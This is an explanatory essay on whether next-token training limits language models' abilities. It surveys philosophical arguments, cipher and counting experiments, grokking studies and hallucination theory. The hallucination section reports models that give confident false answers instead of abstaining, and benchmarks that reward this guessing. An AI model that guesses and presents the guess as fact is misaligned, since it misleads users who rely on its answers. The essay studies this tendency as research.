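Some sceptics grant that a model's behaviour looks intelligent but argue, from how the model was made or how it produces its output, that the behaviour is not evidence of a mental capacity. *Deflating Deflationism* (Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues, 2025) calls this the etiological strategy. Some of these sceptics argue that the capacity is superfluous because the behaviour can be fully explained without it. Others argue that the model's history or machinery rules the capacity out. The table gives the paper's example of each argument.

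| The sceptic points to | Superfluous | Excluded |
|---|---|---|
| Training | A model's reports of experiences are no evidence of consciousness, because its training text contained many such reports | Fluent text is no evidence of understanding, because the model did not learn language by communicating with anyone |
| Mechanism | Apparent assertions are no evidence of beliefs, because next-token prediction explains them | Avoiding "pain" in a game is no evidence of pain, because matrix multiplication needs no body and pain does |

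The sceptic's explanation shows that a capacity is superfluous only if it competes with the explanation that mentions the capacity and is the better of the two. Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues doubt that the two usually compete. When somebody reaches for a glass of water, nerve signals can explain the movement, and so can thirst. It is far from obvious that accepting one explanation means rejecting the other. A sceptic who says that matrix multiplication rules out reasoning has to say the same about neurons or explain the difference.

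The training objective is also often compatible with reasoning, because "predict the next token" covers a wide range of tasks. Completing "2 + 2 =" is an arithmetic problem, and completing "All men are mortal, Socrates is a man, therefore Socrates is" is a logic problem. A model might predict such tokens well because it has learned to reason, or it might have memorized the line about Socrates, which appears in many textbooks. Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues accept that a model may fail to learn logic from its examples, and claim only that nothing about the objective prevents it from learning logic.

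Even when two explanations compete, the simpler one is better only if they are otherwise equally good, and "it predicts the next token" is very uninformative. In the Sally–Anne test from child psychology, Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves, Anne moves it to a box, and the child has to say where Sally will look for it when she returns. Suppose a model correctly answers "in the basket". If it can keep track of what other people believe, it should also pass other tests of this ability. "It predicts the next token" gives no reason to expect either success or failure on them.

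A sceptic could object that this underrates the next-token explanation, since sceptics do predict that small changes to the story will make models fail. Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues reply that this prediction comes from a different hypothesis, that the model passes by superficial pattern matching. That hypothesis is about the learned algorithm, and next-token training is compatible with both it and its rival. Their reply seems right about this test, but they overstate their case when they suggest that such explanations predict nothing. The training objective does predict some errors, for example on tasks whose correct answer is an improbable string of words.

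A sceptic who argues that a model's history excludes a capacity has to say what the capacity requires, and such claims are usually controversial. Researchers disagree, for instance, about whether consciousness requires a body. The sceptic also has to show that the model lacks what is required. Bender and colleagues said that a language model has no model of the reader's state of mind. Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues answer that a model may well learn to represent people's intentions in pretraining, and even more plausibly when developers train it on human preferences. Their answer weakens the sceptic's claim of impossibility, but it is not evidence that any model has learned to represent intentions.

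They concede that appealing to a model's training history may work against reports of conscious experience. A model trained on thousands of descriptions of pain could describe pain whether or not it felt any, so its training offers another plausible explanation for what it says. Capabilities are different, because a correct proof is correct however the system that produced it was trained.

How a system was trained can still undermine what a test seems to show about its abilities, as when the answers were in the training text. Millière and Buckner cite experiments in which networks memorized random labels for millions of examples, so there was no rule to learn. This argument from training history works for many kinds of systems and objectives, but it counts only against particular tests.

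### The parallel with evolution

Kelsey Piper explained in The Argument that post-training makes today's models more than next-token predictors. Some readers replied that post-training only adds layers to a machine that basically still predicts tokens. The blogger Scott Alexander responded in *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* (February 2026) that this is true of people in the same sense that it is true of AI.

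In Alexander's account, two nested optimization processes produced the human mind. The outer one is evolution, which selected genomes for survival and reproduction. A genome can't contain a person's native language or their mother's face, so evolution produced brains that learn. The inner process is learning, and Alexander describes its most powerful form as predictive coding. According to this theory, the brain constantly predicts its next sensory input and adjusts its connections to predict better. For a language model, the AI company takes the place of evolution, and next-token prediction that of predictive coding.

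A mind shaped by evolution or by learning to predict need not think about what it was optimized for. Evolution optimized people for having children, but someone solving an equation isn't thinking about having children. A child may learn to add partly because addition correctly predicts what the teacher will say after "three plus three is", but later the child adds with no sense of predicting anything.

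Alexander supports the parallel with research at Anthropic on how Claude predicts line breaks. A line break is a token, so predicting one is next-token prediction in the narrowest sense. To do it, the model has to track how many characters the current line already contains and compare this with the usual length of a line. The researchers found that Claude represents these quantities as positions along a helix, a corkscrew-shaped curve, in a six-dimensional space, and compares them by rotating the curves. Next-token training produced this procedure, although nothing like it appears in the loss formula.

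The analogy is a good reply to the everyday argument's unstated premise that a system can do only what its training rewarded, since one clear counterexample refutes a claim about all systems. Evolution did not reward anyone for proving theorems about prime numbers, yet people prove them. Alexander's example of a monk who vows celibacy goes further, since the monk uses a brain that evolution shaped for reproduction to decide against reproducing.

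The comparison with evolution is much weaker evidence that language models reason. Selection for survival and reproduction produced moss and jellyfish as well as humans. Nobody could tell whether an organism can do algebra just from knowing that evolution optimized it for reproduction, and the same is true of a network that engineers optimized for prediction.

Alexander admits that the popular form of the analogy mixes up two levels. Evolution corresponds to the company that designs a model, and predictive coding corresponds to next-token training. He uses evolution because more people already accept it. The closer parallel depends on a theory of how brains learn, and he calls the match between the two kinds of prediction very close but not exact.

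Brains also don't start from scratch. Tomaso Poggio, a neuroscientist who worked with Marr, argued in *The Levels of Understanding framework, revised* (2012) that superior learning algorithms alone can't explain how well people learn. He thought people also need "a huge platform of knowledge and priors" that evolution discovered. A language model starts from random weights and gets far more text than a person does. So even if brains and models both learn by predicting, they could arrive at quite different procedures. Alexander allows for some differences in their algorithms, but says the results of both "look like good, normal thinking". The line-break study doesn't establish this, because it examined how a model counts characters, not how it works through a proof.

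Readers of the essay raised other objections. One wrote that the parallel leaves out motive, since people have reasons for what they say and judge it before speaking. Another denied that language models have any model of objects, and others replied by citing experiments in which altering Claude's internals changed what it talked about. Several argued about a study in which AI models failed at the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving a stack of discs between pegs. Some blamed the length of the task, since the solution for 20 discs takes more than a million moves, but one answered that the models were already failing at eight discs, which takes 255. The models in that study are now out of date. Still, these readers were arguing about how trained models behave, which is what a dispute about capability has to address once both sides give up the slogan. As one of them noted, the essay does not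 try to show that models are as intelligent as people, only that being a next-token predictor has no bearing on whether they are.

### Where the training objective belongs

Critics of the slogan who use Marr's levels disagree about which level the training objective belongs to. Ku and colleagues put it at the computational level and compare it to the evolutionary pressures on an animal. They add that it is one of the few things about a language model that engineers specified and therefore know exactly.

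In *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026), Kelly says that calling a language model a pattern matcher does not describe its algorithm, which is still poorly understood. Kelly compares the label to calling a river "just gravity acting on water", which is true of every river and so does not explain why a particular river carved a particular valley.

Hamrick and Mohamed apply the levels to the learning process, so in their analysis of the Atari program DQN, even the neural network belongs to the implementation level. Davies and Khakzar (2024), in *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability*, find this useful for judging how engineers train a network but "orthogonal" to the question of what the network represents or computes. They instead apply the levels to the trained network. This is harder because someone who can't interpret the network's internals can only say that its representations are vectors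 and its algorithm is the forward pass, which is true of every network.

Poggio proposed adding two levels above Marr's three, for learning and evolution. He argued that engineers who know how to make a machine learn to recognize objects can reproduce the ability without understanding the algorithm it learns. Two colleagues whose comments he printed doubted that these should be added as levels. Joel Leibo did not see how learning or evolution could be a level at all, and Keith Nishihara suggested that learning has its own computational theory, algorithms and mechanisms.

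Nishihara's suggestion removes most of the disagreement, because it allows two separate analyses for a language model:

| Level | The training process | The trained network |
|---|---|---|
| Computational | Find weights that give a low loss on the training text | The function the network actually computes, and what makes that function useful |
| Algorithmic | Gradient descent | The learned algorithm |
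| Implementational | The chips that run the training | The chips that run the forward pass |

Next-token prediction is the training objective, so it belongs at the top of the training column. Copying it into the learned-algorithm column means assuming that the network computes exactly what training rewarded.

Two networks can fit the same training data perfectly and still compute different functions. Suppose that in every subtraction problem in a training text, the first number is at least as large as the second, as in 8 − 3 = 5. One network learns to subtract, and another learns to find the distance between the two numbers, whichever is larger. Both answer every training problem correctly and can reach a loss of zero, but given 3 − 8, the first answers −5 and the second answers 5. A researcher who assumes the second network's task is subtraction will think it makes mistakes with negative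 numbers, although it computes distance perfectly. Even flawless training on this text would not have corrected it, because the two functions give the same answer to every problem in the text.

The objective can still be a good first hypothesis about what a network computes. Ku and colleagues use it roughly this way when they compare a model's behaviour with the ideal solution and treat departures from it as something to explain at other levels. But it would be a mistake to keep the hypothesis regardless of what the network turned out to do.

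The scheme has critics. The neuroscientist Pillow (2024), who grew up "revering the three levels", came to think they don't suit many kinds of research, and the rise of deep learning strengthened these doubts. But the objection to the slogan requires only that one system can have several true descriptions, some of which leave out what others contain, not that there are exactly three levels.

### Block's machine

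If descriptions of the objective and the arithmetic leave out the learned algorithm, we can ask whether the algorithm matters once we know how a system behaves. The philosopher Ned Block argued in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) that it does, using the example of an imagined machine that holds perfect conversations but understands nothing.

Block was arguing against the idea, inspired by the Turing test, that intelligence is the capacity to respond sensibly to anything anyone might type. The number of conversations that two people can type in an hour is huge but finite. Block imagined programmers listing every one in which the second party's replies are sensible, perhaps by working out what a particular person would say, and storing the list in a machine. When a judge types a sentence, the machine finds the conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and prints the reply.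 After the judge's next sentence, it looks for conversations that begin with all three sentences so far, and so on. The machine can pass an hour-long test, but Block says it "has the intelligence of a toaster", because the programmers thought of every clever remark it makes.

Block concluded that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on the processing that produces it, but he didn't think the processing had to be human. He imagined Martians who behave as we do but have very different mental mechanisms, and thought it would be chauvinism to call them unintelligent. By this standard, Claude's corkscrew curves are no evidence against its intelligence. Ben-Yami disagrees with Block in *Behaviorism and psychologism*, arguing that the machine's linguistic behaviour shows its lack of intelligence and its internal processes do not.

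If capability means reliable behaviour, Block's machine is capable of an hour's conversation. The algorithm still matters because testers can see only a sample of a system's behaviour and have to predict the rest. Another of Block's examples shows how such predictions can go wrong. Jones plays two chess grandmasters at once, black against one and white against the other, and copies each grandmaster's moves onto the other board. Jones is certain to score one point out of two, either with a win and a loss or with two draws, an excellent result against grandmasters. Someone who knows the method can predict that Jones will do badly against a single opponent, although the scores alone would suggest the opposite.

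Real language models can't be complete versions of Block's machine. Block supposed, admittedly arbitrarily, that there are $10^{15}$ meaningful sentences of 20 words and that an hour's test takes about 100 sentences. This gives

$$(10^{15})^{100} = 10^{1500}$$

possible conversations, far more than the number of particles in the universe. Block needed the machine to be possible only in logic, so this was no problem for the argument. But Millière and Buckner report that the largest version of Llama 2, a model from Meta, has 70 billion weights and learned from 2 trillion tokens. It could store only a vanishingly small share of such a list, so if it responds sensibly in a conversation that nobody has had before, it must be doing something other than looking up the whole exchange.

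That other procedure could still be crude. Block described a machine that combines a small number of stored conversations with tricks like ELIZA's. Millière and Buckner therefore suggest starting from the null hypothesis that a language model is only a lookup machine, then trying to refute it with evidence. They think the evidence does refute it, because models can blend patterns from their training text into new output, although models also sometimes copy long passages. *Against LLM Reductionism*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, also rejects "look-up table" as a description of these systems.

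"It's just a lookup table" is a much better argument than "it just predicts the next token", even when it is false, because it names a procedure. We can infer from that procedure that the system will fail on anything missing from the table. "It just predicts the next token" applies equally to a table of word pairs and a system that can prove theorems.

"It only predicts the next token" fits weak and strong models alike, so refuting the argument built on it does not show that any particular model can reason. Dismissing a bigram model as "just matrix multiplication" would also commit the redescription fallacy, but the bigram model would still be unable to prove anything. A positive conclusion needs a positive premise. Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues offer one for beliefs and desires. They hold that when a system converses coherently and knowledgeably, we may provisionally credit it with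 these states in an undemanding sense, unless we have special reason to think the appearance is misleading. A claim about capability doesn't have to rely on such a default, because researchers can test how many new problems the model solves.

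## The case that the objective predicts where errors fall

A model's training objective may help predict where the model will go wrong, even if "it only predicts the next token" doesn't show what the model is unable to do. *Embers of Autoregression* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2023) develops a method for making such predictions, called teleological because it starts from the problem that shaped a system and works out what strengths and weaknesses to expect. Clark's nutcrackers, for example, bury thousands of seeds every year and retrieve them months later. A biologist knowing only this would expect the birds to have good spatial memory, and they do outperform scrub jays, a related species that relies much less on buried seeds. A system's origins can also cause trouble when its circumstances change. The human spine evolved in animals that walked on four legs, and the strain of walking upright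 contributes to lower back pain.

McCoy and colleagues describe the problem a language model solves in terms of its training task, training text and architecture. Because the task is to predict the next word and the text comes from the internet, they expected how often word sequences appear online to affect a model's answers, even where frequency should be irrelevant. They predicted that models would do better when the right answer is probable text, and better on common tasks than on equally simple rare ones. They expected the probability of the input to matter less than the probability of the answer, because networks often handle unfamiliar inputs well.

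In the journal version, *Embers of autoregression show how large language models are shaped* (2024), McCoy and colleagues state these predictions as tendencies, in the form "for LLMs, X is harder than Y", and reject the form "LLMs can't do X".

### Chanted or changed

One task they used is the shift cipher, which replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places later in the alphabet. Rot-13 uses a shift of 13, so "chanted" becomes "punagrq". A person decodes a message by shifting every letter back, which works equally well for any words, whether or not they make sense together.

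A network that learned from examples may not carry out this procedure exactly. McCoy and colleagues therefore treat decoding as a choice among candidate messages and analyse it with Bayes' rule:

$$P(\text{output} \mid \text{input}) \propto P(\text{input} \mid \text{output}) \times P(\text{output})$$

The likelihood, $P(\text{input} \mid \text{output})$, measures how well a candidate message fits the cipher text. The prior, $P(\text{output})$, is the probability of the message as ordinary text. For an exact decoder, only the right message has a likelihood above zero, so the prior makes no difference. A network's estimates are rarely exact, so it gives some likelihood to near misses too, and the prior can then determine which candidate it outputs.

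Suppose the hidden message is "Because of this, their names were chanted for security reasons." In that sentence, "changed" is much more probable than "chanted", and the rot-13 form of "changed", "punatrq", differs by one letter from the cipher text for "chanted". The table gives illustrative numbers for a network that decodes fairly well.

| Candidate | Prior | Likelihood | Product | Share of the total |
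|---|---|---|---|---|
| chanted (correct) | 0.001 | 0.9 | 0.0009 | 8% |
| changed | 0.999 | 0.01 | 0.00999 | 92% |

The network chooses "changed", although "chanted" fits the cipher text 90 times better. If its decoding improved until the likelihood of "changed" was 0.0001, "chanted" would have a 90% share. A better model should therefore make fewer such errors, but those it still makes should tend towards probable text. The calculation describes the network's answers but not how it arrives at them.

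GPT-4 did decode this sentence with "changed", and it also turned "a bridge of their owl" into "a bridge of their own". It had presumably had little practice with a shift of 10, which is rare online, so the prior should have had even more influence there. At that shift, it decoded a sentence about a university professor who had founded a newspaper as "To be or not to be, that is the question".

### GPT-4's errors

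McCoy and colleagues measured the effect using sentences from a news site as probable messages. They made the least probable messages by replacing some of the words in these sentences with grammatical but unlikely ones, then shuffling the result. GPT-4 decoded 51% of the probable messages from rot-13 and 13% of the least probable ones. When asked to reverse a list of words, it was right 97% of the time if the answer was a probable sentence and 53% of the time if it was an improbable one.

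Shuffled sentences might be harder for some other reason. A more convincing experiment changed a single word in each sentence to a similar-looking but unlikely one, as in the "chanted" example. Both GPT-4 and its smaller predecessor GPT-3.5 gave the more probable sentence more often than the correct one. Here the analysis predicted both the failure and the particular wrong answer, which is much more than "it predicts the next token" could do for the Sally–Anne test.

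McCoy and colleagues also asked GPT-4 to count the items in lists, using 30 lists of each length from 1 to 100. Ku and colleagues report that GPT-4 was right on 97% of the 30-letter lists and 17% of the 29-letter lists, presumably because people write "30" more often. Longer lists are usually harder to count, so length cannot explain this difference. Across all the lists of letters, GPT-4's accuracy followed the number's frequency in web text (rank correlation 0.88) more closely than the number's size (0.76).

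Common tasks were also easier than rare ones. GPT-4 decoded at least half of the messages with shifts of 1, 3 and 13, the most common shifts online, but fewer than 3% with any other shift. It correctly multiplied 328 by 9/5 and added 32, which is the formula for converting Celsius to Fahrenheit. But when asked to multiply 328 by 7/5 and add 31, which takes the same skill, it gave 457.6 instead of 490.2.

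Claude 3, a contemporary model from Anthropic, did well on several rare shifts but was still most accurate on a shift of 13. McCoy and colleagues suggest that it used a more general decoding strategy than the other models they tested. Next-token pretraining apparently left Claude 3 and GPT-4 with the same tendency to do best on 13 but different abilities on other shifts, so the objective does not itself prevent language models from decoding the shifts on which GPT-4 almost always failed.

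The accuracies are also not typical of ordinary use. McCoy and colleagues chose tasks on which they expected errors, and mostly asked for answers without any working. GPT-4 did substantially better on ciphers when they had it work step by step, though the differences between common and rare cases remained. They also left GPT-4's post-training out of their analysis because they assumed that the much longer pretraining had shaped it more.

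### A model trained to reason

In September 2024 OpenAI released a preview of o1, which it had trained by reinforcement learning to solve problems with a chain of thought. In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) repeated some of the earlier tests on it. Its accuracy on ciphers ranged from 47% for the least probable messages to 92% for the most probable. Across the four tasks that varied the answer's probability, o1 also tended to use more reasoning tokens when the answer was improbable.

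The model did about equally well on the common and rare versions of the original tasks, such as decoding messages with shifts of 13 and 12. But its scores were so high that they could have hidden a difference, so McCoy and colleagues made two of the tasks harder. When all the words in a list began with "i", the model sorted them into alphabetical order much better than into reverse alphabetical order. When the encoded messages were improbable, it decoded a shift of 13 better than a shift of 12.

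Token counts can reveal a difference that accuracy doesn't. When asked to form words from the first letters of other words, o1 was right 100% of the time. When asked to use second letters, a much rarer task, it was right 99.9% of the time but used far more tokens.

GPT-4 and o1 are now well out of date, so their scores don't show how well a current model decodes ciphers or counts letters. The o1 results do show how to test a newer model for the same tendency. A perfect score on the original tasks wouldn't rule it out, so a researcher would have to compare how much working the model does or make the tasks harder.

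### Facts that appear once

Researchers have also used the training objective to predict hallucinations, which are plausible false statements. Adam Kalai, a researcher at OpenAI, and his co-authors asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates, all wrong.

Kalai and Santosh Vempala proved in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) that certain base models must produce some falsehoods, even if their training text contains none. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues extended the proof to models that answer questions and can say "I don't know".

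The proof concerns arbitrary facts, such as birthdays, which a model can't work out from other facts. Suppose ten sentences in a training text state birthdays. Four give Einstein's, three give Marie Curie's, and the other three are about three people whom the text never mentions again. These one-off facts make up 30% of the sentences. A method that goes back to Alan Turing uses this share to estimate the chance that the next such sentence will be about somebody new. If users ask about people as often as texts mention them, roughly 30% of their questions will be about people missing from the training text.

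For those people, a model does best by giving each of the 365 days the same probability, for an expected loss of $\ln 365$, or 5.9 nats. If it then writes a date, it will be wrong 364 times out of 365. It could avoid the error by saying "I don't know", but giving that answer any probability raises the loss on a text in which people always state the date. A model that gave "I don't know" a probability of 0.9 and divided the rest equally among the dates would have a loss of 8.2 nats, so next-token training on such a text favours guessing.

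Kalai and colleagues made this precise by comparing two tasks, producing valid statements and sorting valid statements from false ones. A base model can do the sorting if a statement counts as valid whenever the model gives it more than a certain probability. Kalai and colleagues proved that the model's rate of false statements is at least about twice its error rate at sorting, minus some corrections. When the training text contains no clue to which birthday is right, the model can't sort well, so it must also produce false statements.

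For arbitrary facts, their theorem gives the following bound, which holds with a probability of at least 99%:

$$\text{err} \ge \text{sr} - \frac{2}{|E|} - \frac{35 + 6\ln N}{\sqrt{N}} - \delta$$

Here err is the share of the model's answers that are false, and sr is the share of training examples whose fact appears only once. $|E|$ is the number of possible wrong answers to a question, $N$ is the number of training examples, and $\delta$ measures one kind of miscalibration. For all the answers the model considers more probable than some threshold, $\delta$ is the difference between their total probability under the model and their frequency in the training distribution.

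Suppose a text has 100 million birthday examples and 20% of them are one-off facts. With 364 wrong dates for each person, the bound is

$$0.20 - 0.0055 - 0.0146 - \delta \approx 0.18 - \delta,$$

so a model with $\delta$ at zero gives a false date at least 18% of the time. Kalai and colleagues also proved that some calibrated model does almost this well, with an error rate of at most 20.1% in this example. With only 10,000 examples, the third term alone would be about 0.90 and the bound would guarantee nothing.

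The training objective pushes $\delta$ towards zero. If the model's total probability for those answers were too high or too low, scaling it down or up would reduce the loss, so training tends to remove the mismatch. Kalai and colleagues point to GPT-4, whose probabilities on multiple-choice questions were well calibrated after pretraining and less so after reinforcement learning.

A model can escape the bound by abstaining. If it always answers "I don't know", it makes no false statements, which the theorem allows because the model's $\delta$ is large. Kalai and colleagues describe a more useful example, a program that answers what it can with a database and a calculator and says "I don't know" to everything else. They conclude that hallucinations are inevitable only for base models.

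The theory fits experiments better as a general tendency than as an exact formula. In *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (2025), Miao and Kearns tried to estimate how strongly one-off facts and miscalibration each affect hallucination, but their estimates varied considerably with the type of model, its capacity and the data. The 2023 proof also uses an unusual definition of a fact. Under that definition, *Innovation* (2026) explains, a model trained on Wikipedia hallucinates whenever it produces a statement that isn't in Wikipedia, even a true one.

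### Guessing after post-training

Companies could use post-training to teach models to abstain, but Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests discourage it. Of ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know". On such a test, if a model has a 30% chance of being right, guessing earns 0.3 points on average and abstaining earns none. If a wrong answer lost a point, guessing would average −0.4. Kalai and colleagues want mainstream benchmarks to penalize wrong answers and state the penalty in the instructions.

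The testing firm Artificial Analysis uses a benchmark of factual questions, *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, to measure how often models guess. It takes the questions a model did not answer correctly and calculates the share that the model answered wrongly instead of partially or not at all. The firm calls this the hallucination rate. The table combines rates from the benchmark's page with those in Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026). The Gemini models ran at high reasoning effort and the GPT models at maximum effort.

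| Model | Wrong answers as a share of questions not answered correctly |
|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 11% |
| Command A+ | 14% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 55% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 59% |

A low rate doesn't mean that a model knows more. Claude Fable 5.1 got the most questions right on the same benchmark (68%), but its net score, which subtracts points for wrong answers, was 46. Gemini 4 Carbon had the highest net score, 54, and Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) had already listed it first on this benchmark in October.

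All these models were pretrained on text, so this shared stage can't explain why one guesses about fifteen times as often as another. The models also differ in size, training text and post-training, so the comparison isn't a controlled experiment. But it fits the theorem, which applies to base models and doesn't address how far post-training can reduce guessing. Someone who knew only that a chatbot started as a next-token predictor couldn't tell whether its guessing rate would be closer to 4% or 59%.

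The rate can also change quickly. On an earlier set of questions, Artificial Analysis (2026) found a rate of 51% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, down from 92% for its predecessor. When the firm launched the benchmark in November 2025, all but three models were more likely to give a wrong answer than a right one (*AA-Omniscience*, 2025). The firm's overall index of model intelligence now gives separate credit for a low hallucination rate (*Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*). Kalai and colleagues recommend this sort of incentive, although accuracy still carries twice the weight in the index.

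### Objective or word frequency?

These predictions may depend less on next-token prediction than the phrase "embers of autoregression" suggests. McCoy and colleagues write that any system that models text would likely be sensitive to the probability of text, and that any system that learns from statistics would likely be sensitive to how common a task is. People also do better on tasks they have practised and read probable sentences more easily. McCoy and colleagues suspect that these effects are weaker in people, but they did not test people on the same tasks.

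Kalai and colleagues say their analysis applies to any model that learns the distribution of language, including one that could produce a whole document at once, so it does not rely on next-word prediction. They compare calling a model "autocomplete" to saying that people speak one word at a time.

The objective and the text together don't determine a model's errors. Kalai and colleagues give the example of a trigram model that has to complete "She lost it and was completely out of" and the same sentence beginning with "He". The model predicts from only the last two words, "out of", so it makes the same prediction whether the right ending is "her mind" or "his mind", and it must be wrong at least half the time. A transformer trained on the same text with the same objective can use the first word. Similarly, DeepSeek-V3 counted two or three Ds in "DEEPSEEK", while DeepSeek's reasoning model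 R1 spelled out the word and counted one. Kalai and colleagues attribute part of the difficulty to the tokenizer, which cuts the word into "D", "EEP", "SEE" and "K".

The results for o1 can't separate the effect of the objective from that of word frequency. McCoy and colleagues think o1 probably went through next-word training before its reinforcement learning, so either the next-word objective or word frequency could have caused its remaining errors. The two are hard to separate even in principle because the loss is an average over the training text, so giving an example three times as much weight has the same effect as including it three times. An experiment would therefore have to vary the frequencies and the kind of prediction independently.

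A researcher could do this with two text collections that differ only in how often each number appears. "30" would be much more common than "29" in one collection, as it is on the internet, and equally common in the other. The researcher would train networks of the same design on each collection, some to predict the next token and others to fill in blanks, as BERT was trained to do. The researcher would then train all of them in the same way to count the letters in lists, with equally many lists of each length, and compare their accuracy on new lists of 29 and 30 letters.

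| Result | Most likely source of the effect |
|---|---|
| 30 is easier after training on the uneven text, with either objective | Word frequencies |
| 30 is easier only after next-token training on the uneven text | Next-token prediction combined with word frequencies |
| 30 is easier even after training on the balanced text | Something else, such as the special role of multiples of ten |

Researchers could train another group of networks only with rewards for correct counts, giving them more practice on lists of 30 items than on lists of 29. If these networks also did better on lists of 30, that would show that uneven practice is enough to produce the effect without any training to predict text.

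A user deciding which answers to check doesn't need to know whether training a model to fill in blanks would produce the same errors, because unusual answers and obscure facts deserve more suspicion either way. The question matters more for the everyday argument that a model "only predicts the next token." If filling in blanks did produce the same errors, they would be evidence that a model had learned from unevenly distributed text, but weak evidence about next-token prediction in particular.

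## Whether one objective fixes one algorithm

People who draw conclusions about a model's abilities from its training objective often assume the objective determines which procedure the model learns. Researchers can't yet work out the complete procedure of a large language model, so they test this assumption on much smaller networks. They choose tasks with known answers and networks simple enough to analyze after training.

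Adding hours on a 12-hour clock is a task of this kind. Three hours after ten o'clock is one o'clock, so 10 + 3 = 1 on the clock. With 12 starting hours and 12 durations, there are 144 such sums. Suppose a training text contains 100 of them and leaves out the other 44.

One network stores the 100 training answers in a table. Another treats each hour as a turn of 30°. For 8 + 6, it turns 240° and then another 180°, which makes 420°, or a full circle and 60°, so it answers 2. Both networks give every training answer a probability of 1, so both have zero training loss. The network that rotates also gets all 44 sums left out of training right, but the other network's table has no entries for them. If that network gives all 12 hours the same probability, its loss on each of those sums is $\ln 12$, or 2.48 nats, and random guessing would get about 4 of the 44 right.

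Many other networks would also have zero training loss. There are $12^{44}$ (about $3 \times 10^{47}$) ways to answer the 44 missing sums, all compatible with perfect answers to the other 100, and only one of them is correct addition. If trained networks tend to learn correct addition, something besides the training loss must favour it.

### From a table to rotations

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), Nanda, Chan and colleagues ran this experiment on a clock with 113 hours. They trained a one-layer transformer for 40,000 passes over 30% of the 12,769 possible sums, or about 3,800. They used weight decay, a common technique that shrinks every weight slightly at each training step.

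The network soon got every training sum right but did badly on the rest. After about 10,000 passes through the data, its accuracy on the unseen sums rose to nearly 100%. Researchers call this delayed improvement grokking.

Nanda and colleagues then worked out how the trained network added. It turns each number $a$ into a point on a circle, with coordinates $\cos(w_k a)$ and $\sin(w_k a)$, where $w_k = 2\pi k/113$. The whole number $k$, called the frequency, sets how many times the numbers 0 to 112 wind around the circle. The network combines the two points with identities from school trigonometry. If $\alpha = w_k a$ and $\beta = w_k b$ are the angles of the points, one of these identities is

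$$\cos(\alpha+\beta) = \cos\alpha\cos\beta - \sin\alpha\sin\beta.$$

The network then gives each possible answer $c$ a score that is roughly a weighted sum of $\cos(w_k(a+b-c))$ over several frequencies. A cosine is largest when its angle is zero, so the correct answer gets the highest score.

The network used five frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. One would not be enough. At frequency 14, an answer that is off by 8 gets a cosine of 0.998, close to the correct answer's 1, because 14 × 8 is 112, one short of a full cycle of 113. At frequency 35, the same wrong answer gets −0.99. The network adds the scores from each frequency, and only the correct answer scores high at all five.

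To check this account, Nanda and colleagues removed parts of the computation. Removing any of the five frequencies from the output raised the loss a lot. Removing everything else lowered the loss by 70%, so the rest of the output was slightly harmful noise.

They also followed the change from one procedure to the other during training:

| Passes through the data | Inside the network | Loss on training sums | Loss on unseen sums |
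|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1,400 | It memorizes the training sums | Falls | Stays high |
| 1,400 to 9,400 | The rotation procedure forms and gradually takes over | Flat | Stays high |
| 9,400 to 14,000 | Weight decay removes the memorized answers | Stays low | Drops suddenly |

During the 8,000 passes in the middle row, neither loss showed that the network was changing. Nanda and colleagues detected the change by deleting the five frequencies from the network's output and measuring how well it still did on the training sums. It did worse and worse as training continued, which means it was relying more on rotation even for sums it had already memorized.

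Once the network had memorized the training answers, switching to the rotation procedure could do little to reduce its prediction loss. Weight decay favored the switch because the rotation procedure works with smaller weights. Without weight decay or some similar pressure, the networks never grokked this task. *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (2023) also treats training on this task as a competition between circuits that memorize and circuits that generalize. When Nanda and colleagues used enough training data, training and test loss fell together, with no delay before the network generalized.

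If we count weight decay as part of the objective, then the objective did favour rotation. But the everyday argument is only about what a model learned to predict, which here was the same before and after the switch.

In *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, Beckmann and Queloz (2025) use grokking as evidence against the view that networks only collect surface statistics. They note that a network's internal complexity often falls just as it begins to generalize, which suggests that it has replaced many separate facts with a simpler rule. For modular addition, researchers found the rule itself, so the argument doesn't depend on inferring it from the fall in complexity.

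### Clocks and pizzas

Networks that give identical answers can compute them in different ways. In *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023), Zhong, Liu and colleagues trained two kinds of network to add on a clock with 59 hours. One was an ordinary one-layer transformer, and the other had its attention fixed so that it always weighted the tokens equally. Both learned to add perfectly, and both represented the numbers as points on circles.

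The ordinary transformer seemed to add angles, as Nanda and colleagues had described, a method Zhong and colleagues call the clock algorithm. The network with fixed attention averaged the two points instead. On a 12-hour face, the point halfway between 6 and 8 lies in the direction of 7, and the point halfway between 12 and 2 lies in the direction of 1. Since 7 and 1 are opposite each other, both halfway points are on the same line through the centre, and that line represents 2, the correct answer to both sums. Each answer has its own line, and the network has to find the one nearest to the average. This divides the face into slices, so Zhong and colleagues call this method the pizza algorithm.

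The pizza algorithm cannot tell sums apart when the two numbers are opposite each other on the clock face. The average of 1 and 7 is the centre of the face, and so is the average of 2 and 8, although the sums are 8 and 10. A network can make up for this by using several circles with the numbers in different orders. The pizza network's accuracy was 91.4% with three circles but fell to 32.8% when Zhong and colleagues left it only one, with the errors concentrated on pairs far apart on that circle. The formula for the pizza algorithm explained about 99% of the variation in the network's scores, and the formula for the clock algorithm only 75%.

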